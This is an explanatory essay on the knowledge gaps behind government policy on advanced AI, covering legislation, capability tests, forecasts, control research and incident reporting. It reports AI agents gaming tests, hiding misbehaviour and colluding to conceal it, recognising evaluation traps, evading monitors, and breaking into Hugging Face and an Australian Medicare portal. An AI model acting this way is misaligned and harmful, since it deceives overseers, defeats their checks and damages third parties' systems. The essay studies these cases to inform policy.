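# What governments do not know about advanced AI, and how far it limits their policy choices

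## The choices governments face and what can limit them

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems, and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions or working through a long job on a computer, whereas older AI products each did one thing. Developers and officials often call these systems frontier models. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments have begun to decide what, if anything, to require of those companies, although much is still unknown about the systems and about what regulation would do.

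Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and they have set one in two ways. The first is by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25. The second is by what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, according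 to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Abilities are closer to what worries people, but somebody has to test for them, and tests can miss things.

Policymakers are the people who set, draft or enforce public policy, including legislators, ministers, their advisers and agency officials. Agencies sometimes act without waiting for legislators. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department forced the developer Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June 2026. The department used export controls, a power Congress created for other purposes, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

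### The main policy choices

Most proposals come down to seven courses, which a government can combine.

- Disclosure duties make developers tell officials or the public how they manage risk and what has gone wrong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (in effect from 1 January 2027) oblige the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.
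- Testing before release puts a model through trials for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, before customers can use it. The developer, an outside auditor or a public body may run the trials. The US federal version is voluntary: developers let intelligence agencies screen their models first, reports TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster.
- Licensing forbids a company to train or release certain models until an agency gives permission. An emergency power works the other way round. Under the FRONTIER Act a company could go ahead unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk" and ordered it to stop.
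- Liability lets people sue the developer or operator of an AI system that harms them. The state leaves it to the company to work out how to make the system safe, and relies on the prospect of damages to make it try. Two bills in Crowell & Moring's survey would allow such suits over hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves.
- Chip export controls restrict who abroad can get the processors on which companies train and run advanced AI. The seller must obtain a licence. Since 19 November 2026 the US requirement has also covered chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters in China, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
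- An agreed slowdown or ban commits developers or states to build more slowly, to stop for a time, or never to build certain systems. One country can legislate for itself, and the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard the public. An agreement between countries also needs verification, some way of checking that each side keeps to it.
- Leaving the matter to companies means that developers write their own rules and police them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a halfway form, an industry body on the model of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA functions only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves and oversees its work.

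These options require very different amounts of knowledge. To license models, an agency has to know what would make one safe enough to release. It can start collecting incident reports while knowing much less, and it learns something from each report.

### Knowledge, capacity and political will

A government that does nothing about advanced AI may not know what to do, may lack the means to do it, or may not want to.

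A knowledge gap is something a policymaker does not know that affects which policy to choose. In late November 2026 a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, but investigators had not yet established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Stricter duties on the developer might help prevent the next attack if criminals had misused a commercial model, but would do very little if a foreign state had used a model of its own.

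Capacity is the money, staff, expertise and legal powers a government has for carrying out a policy. American companies have promised the White House a good deal about safety, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody has made clear which agency should judge whether they keep those promises, or by what threshold. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want a new regulator with strong powers, find the same hole: current proposals assume a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and the United States has none. Agreement from such opposite quarters is fairly good evidence that the hole is real. (They disagree about the danger it poses. Cato's main worry is a president who can punish any company he likes without giving reasons.)

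Political will is the readiness of those with power to adopt and enforce a policy despite its disadvantages to them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. But President Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

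One way to find out which limit is holding a government back is to ask whether it would act if that limit were removed. This is hard to answer from outside. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the British government was struggling to agree how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address. The cause could be ignorance or reluctance, and a minister who would rather not act has a reason to plead ignorance.

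### Who has the missing knowledge

Nobody knows the answers to some questions about advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, described itself in November 2026 as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, IBTimes UK reported. It also warned that, on the current course, AI systems' abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Governments cannot pass a law to find out how fast that will happen. Research may narrow the range of estimates, and time will too.

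Only the companies have some of the information that governments lack. Wiblin lists questions that Congress could put to their staff under oath: which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now and with how much computing power, what experiments underlie OpenAI's claim that a new design did little to make its models harder to monitor, and whether any company has run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. The remedy here is a legal right to ask, and Britain has moved towards one. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms wherever in the world they are.

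A question can turn out to belong in a different class than it first seemed. Wiblin would also ask Anthropic for its evidence that using AI systems to build better AI systems is safe. The company may have strong evidence that it has not published, or it may have very little. If it has very little, the hearing would usefully show that nobody knows whether the practice is safe.

Officials sometimes lack knowledge that experts already have. AI was a "largely peripheral" concern for Burnham when he took office in July 2026, and his learning curve has been "steep", according to the Financial Times, as quoted in the round-up *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* in The Week. The same round-up quotes a Politico journalist who describes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as the government's most prominent and perhaps only "AI-understander". These are reporters' impressions, not measurements.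 Still, commentators credit much of the change in Burnham to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British state, so the knowledge he needed was already inside government. Gaps of this sort are the easiest to close because a briefing may be enough, provided someone asks for it and believes it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Policymakers faced a version of this problem long before AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a young technology because few people depend on it and little money is tied up in it, but nobody can yet say with much confidence what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car.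 A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads, which people could already see. Nobody could then have foreseen the car's larger effects with enough certainty to justify controls.

Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the late, expensive stage in their account of "regulatory debt", the old laws and quick fixes on which American technology policy rests. Congress passed privacy laws in response to individual scandals. In 1988, for instance, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee, but it never passed a general privacy law for business. Companies now train AI models on data from those lightly regulated markets and reach the public through search engines, browsers and app stores. A rule that applies only to AI developers would leave those markets and distribution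 channels as they are.

Control tends to get harder with time, but a shock can suddenly make it easier. Wiblin thinks that after a severe enough warning shot (a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that changes minds about the danger), the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times what it is today. That is a guess, and he wants people to draft good legislation now so that it is ready. He also expects that by then the typical legislator in the debate will know much less about AI, and that the public may want companies punished. If he is right, then as in Collingridge's dilemma, governments would have the most power to act when the people using it understood AI poorly.

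The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a federal proposal to block state rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". When a technology moves this fast, the time between knowing enough to regulate it and being too late to change it may be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. Governments then face an evidence dilemma, in which acting before the evidence is in may produce bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

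### The position in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The Trump administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised on 29 September at the launch of an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

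Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November and will take control in January (Associated Press, *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump*, 2026). By 1 December they led by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to join them.

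Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the federal FRONTIER Act so that it would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones; her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues note. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put three bills on chip exports to China into the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

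The European Union has gone furthest through legislation. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers under the Act from August 2026.

Britain has no statute written for advanced AI, and the clause on inspecting companies is still a proposal. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Burnham has acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough as AI grows more capable. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks,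 independent checks and public benefit.

China governs AI mainly through administrative rules. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for public chatbots and similar services that could sway opinion. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for it on 10 November but did not say whether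 it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

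## What nobody yet knows about advanced AI and its regulation

Five unknowns matter most when a government chooses between policies: what advanced systems can do, how fast they will improve, whether people can keep more capable systems under control, what effects regulation has, and how anyone could carry out and verify a slowdown. Developers have unpublished evidence on some of these points, but their researchers are often unsure how to interpret it.

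### What the systems can do

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not reliably measure its abilities. METR's usual measure is the "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours. This does not mean that the model can work alone for ten hours, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in a January note.

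GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. On others, it added code to its interim submissions to find out what the hidden marking tests contained. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

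| How METR marked the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The figures are so far apart because the estimate for a strong model depends mostly on the longest tasks. If the cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls off on tasks of around 11 hours. If it counts as success, the model hardly fails any tasks, and METR has to guess how long a task would have to be, beyond the longest in the set, before the model started to fail. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the upper limit rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

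None of the three figures shows what the model could have done if it had been unable to cheat, which is what a regulator would want to know. A regulator worried about hacking might also reply that finding holes in a test environment is the ability at issue. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-run trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is sensible, but it rests partly on the trend, and a regulator runs tests to catch a model that departs from the trend.

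Better tests help for a while. The newsletter Understanding AI describes what happened to MMLU, once a standard exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies then stopped reporting scores. METR has responded to the same problem by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check their answers and reward correct ones in training. Most benchmarks rely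 on the same automatic checking, so they test models where training works best.

How much that overstates the models' abilities is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses records of how companies use AI in their own research to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular code might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives a success rate of 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's records therefore support a task length of 16 minutes if the model must succeed 80% of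 the time, or about three hours if succeeding about half the time is enough. OpenAI's agents also did better at some types of work than others, succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code on which its models run.

A law based on what a system can do needs a measurement that an agency could defend against a company's legal challenge. If Congress set the limit at a 50-hour horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below it or far above it depending on how testers scored its cheating. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to keep using training computation as their threshold, even though it is a poor measure of danger. With reliable tests, an agency could require licenses for dangerous models and exempt large but harmless ones.

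### How fast they will improve

Serious forecasters differ by more than twenty years on when very advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In its latest results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, and each generation arrives sooner than the last.

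The two are forecasting different things. The Institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system might automate AI research long before it could do better than a good barrister. But this explains less of the gap than it seems to, because if Kokotajlo is right, automated research would soon produce a system that could do that too. Timing also explains some of the gap, since the panel answered in April and May, and the Institute has itself suggested that recent benchmark results show its median expert substantially underestimating progress. The rest is a disagreement about whether AI's help with AI research will compound or be held back by work that models do badly.

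The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but called that estimate very uncertain.

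Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. There are also reasons to question the doubling. METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period and that its index covers tasks that are easy to mark. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This need not contradict METR's finding on computation, because spending covers more than training computation. But inputs and AI assistance cannot each account for most of the gain.

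Gregory Lewis (2026) raised a deeper problem in *General capability*, three months before METR reported. To say that progress has doubled in speed, one needs a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. No one has shown that any measure of AI ability works that way. If a point near the top of Anthropic's index represents less improvement than a point lower down, the company's models could gain points twice as fast without improving twice as fast. If it represents more, the index could understate how much progress has sped up.

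The evidence also depends on which models one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic built its model Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. He thinks that reading fails once unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. A legislator relying on published results would have been some months behind.

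Staff impressions are weak evidence of how much AI raises productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, finding that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and how it framed its questions. METR also found that Anthropic's wider argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

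Anthropic has made a promise that depends on this quantity. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time AI helps the company make two years of progress in one, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached that threshold. METR's best estimates put the company at or just below it, and the range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has crossed it. A government that wrote such a threshold into law would face the same disagreement over whether a company had crossed it, and penalties would depend on the answer.

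The speed of AI progress matters to policy mainly because institutions take time to build. If Kokotajlo is right, a licensing agency that Congress created in 2027 would still be hiring staff when it was needed, and an emergency power to halt a training run would be far more useful. If the Institute's panel is right, detailed rules written for today's models would be obsolete long before the dangerous systems arrived, and governments would do better to spend the time training inspectors and collecting incident reports. Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it happened by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

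### Whether people can keep more capable systems under control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. That has not happened on any large scale, but systems have acted against their developers' wishes. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a days-long break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation METR published in August.

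Nobody can tell from such incidents how more capable systems will behave, and good behaviour would not settle the question either. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal what it had done, and OpenAI reported that one copy of the model had tried to instruct another to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these fairly open misdeeds, it would probably catch worse ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. A clean record could mean that a model has learned to behave or that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

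Researchers usually try to tell the two apart by setting traps, in which the model has a chance to misbehave when it seems that nobody is looking. This works only if the model takes the situation to be real. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the behaviour tests from the ability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a trap can avoid it and still misbehave elsewhere.

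A model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers, is another source of evidence. OpenAI told METR that it does not train its models against that text. The reason is that a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot tell how the company trained it. METR thinks the usual tests before release cannot rule out concealment, because ruling it out takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

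Access helps with present models. It is harder to study whether the methods will still work once systems are more capable than the people and programs checking them, because no such system exists yet. Researchers can imitate the situation by having a weak monitor watch a stronger model, or the reverse. In METR's results from October 2025, monitors spotted hidden work more easily when the hidden task was hard, but small models could learn to evade larger monitors. Experiments like these can expose a method that fails, but a method that passes may still fail later against a system more capable than any in the experiment.

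Nobody yet knows whether developers can keep powerful AI systems under control with reasonable care, and much of the disagreement over policy comes from this. If they can, disclosure, audits and liability could be enough, because they give companies reasons to take care. If nobody knows how to control these systems, care won't help, and liability is useless against a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants a pause until the security of AI systems and their alignment (making them pursue what people intend) are much better. Someone who thinks control depends mainly on diligence would find that needlessly drastic.

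### What regulation does

The laws on advanced AI are all recent; California's SB 53, for example, took effect in January 2026. METR's staff have written a guide to what SB 53, the EU's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require of developers. It is much harder to find out what the laws achieve, only partly because they are new.

To measure a law's effect, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Economists often compare firms that a law covers with similar firms that it doesn't. This is hard to do for advanced AI because the same few companies fall under nearly every law, and a safety framework that a company writes for California in effect applies everywhere. There are also too few developers just above or just below the threshold of 10^26 operations for a comparison between the two groups to mean much.

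Companies also change their behaviour for other reasons. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. SB 53 was in force throughout, but OpenAI says the growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face hacking incident in July. Nobody can say how much the new law, the incident and that year's pressure from the White House each contributed.

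The disasters legislators most want to prevent are also rare, which makes it hard to tell whether a law is working. Suppose a law succeeded in halving the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. A year without a catastrophe would be almost as likely without the law (98%) as with it (99%), so even a decade without one would reveal very little about the law's effect. Researchers can instead study intermediate steps, such as how soon companies report incidents, whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release, and whether auditors see what they ask for. These are worth knowing, but a company can do well on all of them and still build something dangerous. More time does not always settle the question either. Specialists still dispute the effects of chip export controls, which have a longer record than any of these laws.

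If disclosure laws turn out to change what companies do, a government could reasonably require nothing more. The case for licensing or mandatory testing is stronger if companies only publish what they would have done anyway. Whether disclosure laws work also matters to the American debate over whether federal law should override state law, because overriding a state law that has no effect would lose little.

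### How a slowdown could work

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for tools to manage the pace of AI development, but nobody has built them yet. A slowdown needs a quantity to limit and a way to check that each side complies, and neither is settled.

Computing power is the obvious thing for an international agreement to limit. Large training runs need many specialised chips in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, so inspectors can find the data centres and count the chips. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that is training a new model. A limit on computation would also miss part of the progress. If METR is right that Anthropic doubled its pace of progress without faster growth in training computation, two countries could keep to a freeze on that growth while their companies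 sped up.

OpenAI has suggested measuring the result instead. In November it published figures on how the "perplexity" of its models had improved over the years and proposed using the measure to pace development, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better, and developers could in principle agree on how fast it may fall. But the figure describes only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text. Many recent gains in coding and mathematics came from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. An agreement on perplexity would not limit that stage, and it would rely on each company's own figures unless outsiders could run the measurement.

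A limit on releases would be the easiest to check because releases are public. But Anthropic trained at least three models this year that it kept for internal use, and its staff used AI of that kind to speed up their research. Under a ban on releases, companies could still privately use AI to develop more capable AI.

The problem is worse between countries because neither side will let the other's inspectors copy its models or read its military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford examined several agreements that states might reach and how each could be verified. They reasoned that states may refuse a deal they cannot check. Researchers can answer the engineering questions by building prototypes and having experts try to cheat them, but a working prototype would not settle whether Beijing and Washington would accept the inspectors.

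Governments would choose differently if they knew whether an agreement to slow down AI development could be reliably verified. Verification would let a state agree to slow down without having to trust its rival. Without it, a state that fears losing control of its own systems has to either slow down alone or carry on and try to hold its rivals back with export controls.

### How the unknowns combine

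Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compared three broad strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024). In cooperative development, the leading countries build advanced AI under shared safety arrangements. In strategic advantage, one country or alliance tries to build it first and uses its lead to manage the danger. A global moratorium stops development everywhere. They ranked the strategies under different assumptions about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how hard it would be to align, and the ranking changed with both. Cooperation came out best when there was plenty of time and alignment was manageable. Strategic advantage did better when time was short or alignment was moderately difficult. A moratorium, which they thought would be very hard to achieve, became the best choice mainly when alignment was extremely difficult.

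Countries need years to negotiate and build joint institutions, so cooperation is harder when time is short. A country with a clear lead can use some of it to work on safety, which helps if a few extra months are enough to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. Otherwise, that country is just the first to lose control.

Current proposals fit these strategies well enough to show the assumptions behind each. The American bills on chip exports to China make most sense as part of a bid for strategic advantage, Burnham's Manchester Compact as cooperation, and the Sanders–Casar bill as a moratorium within one country. Someone who expects general AI in 2050 and thinks alignment is tractable should prefer Burnham's approach. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's timeline and Christiano's worries should want a moratorium, even though that timeline leaves the least time to work out how to verify one.

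The comparison rests on reasoning, since nobody has tried any of the three strategies with advanced AI. It also treats the timeline as fixed, although the choice of strategy would affect it. A country that races for advantage gives its rivals a reason to race too, which helps bring about the short timeline that made racing look sensible. A moratorium rates poorly partly because it would be hard to enforce, so good verification would improve its rating even if nobody learned anything new about alignment.

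### What research can settle in time

A few months' work would resolve some of these unknowns. Testers could close the loopholes that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited and rerun the tasks. Engineers could build verification equipment and let others attack it. A legislature could require Anthropic to show the evidence it redacted to an official with the right clearance, so that the remaining disagreement would at least be about the evidence. Such work is worth paying for before a decision if the result could change what a government does, which is the idea behind the value of information.

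Experiments can also measure how much AI speeds up researchers, though their design has to change as the technology does. In 2025 METR randomly varied whether experienced programmers could use AI on their own projects, and found that they took 19% longer with it. By February 2026 so many people relied on AI that the people and tasks in the follow-up study were no longer typical, and METR had to redesign it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. Those using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task, but with more tasks and more people the method could replace polls of staff.

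Research cannot answer in advance the questions that matter most in the long run, such as how to control a system more capable than its overseers, how companies will behave under a licensing law, and whether a rival state will cheat on an agreement. Governments learn the answers by building the system, passing the law or signing the agreement, and each of those steps may be hard to reverse. The evidence dilemma is most severe for these questions. Holden Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warns that waiting for a rigorous understanding of the dangers could mean waiting too long.

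## What companies and experts know but officials do not

What companies or specialists know still has to reach the right officials. A 2026 break-in at an Australian government website is an unusually well-documented example of how long that can take.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get unpublished data from a national health institute and failed. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found it could run commands on the server without a password. It read parts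 of the site's program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But the government's systems did not detect the break-in. OpenAI does not seem to have noticed it either until it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, a check it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the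 national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

That makes 92 days in all. For up to 54 of them, apparently nobody knew about the breach. For at least 29, OpenAI knew but had not told the government. For the last nine, the government had the company's email, but the people who would have to respond had not heard of it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. A law requiring immediate notice would have dealt with the 29 days. To shorten the 54, companies would have to monitor their agents better, and to shorten the nine, officials in Canberra would have had to read the email and alert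 the responders sooner.

OpenAI found the break-in only because it went looking. A developer that never searches its old runs has no such incidents to report, and a reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it some reason not to search. OpenAI told Australia about a break-in that Australia might never have found. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI then faced a government taskforce, a forensic investigation and a stronger case for Australian AI legislation in 2027.

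The company also told the public less than it told the agency. In its public statement, it mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In the email, which ABC News later obtained, it disclosed that the agent could run instructions on the server and had written a file there. An official trying to judge how dangerous such agents are would need the details in the email.

### What the law obliges companies to reveal

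California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers that have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU sets a lower threshold for operations and applies it regardless of revenue.

| Law | What the developer must publish | What it must tell officials | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
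| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | A summary of the training data | Serious incidents, technical documentation, and whatever the Commission requests | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Even if all three laws had been fully in force in June, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report the Medicare break-in. California's SB 53 treats an incident as critical if stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining test is whether a model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised such a risk. An agent that breaks into a government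 website and hurts nobody meets none of these tests. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but a break-in at a little-used Australian statistics portal would be hard to fit under it.

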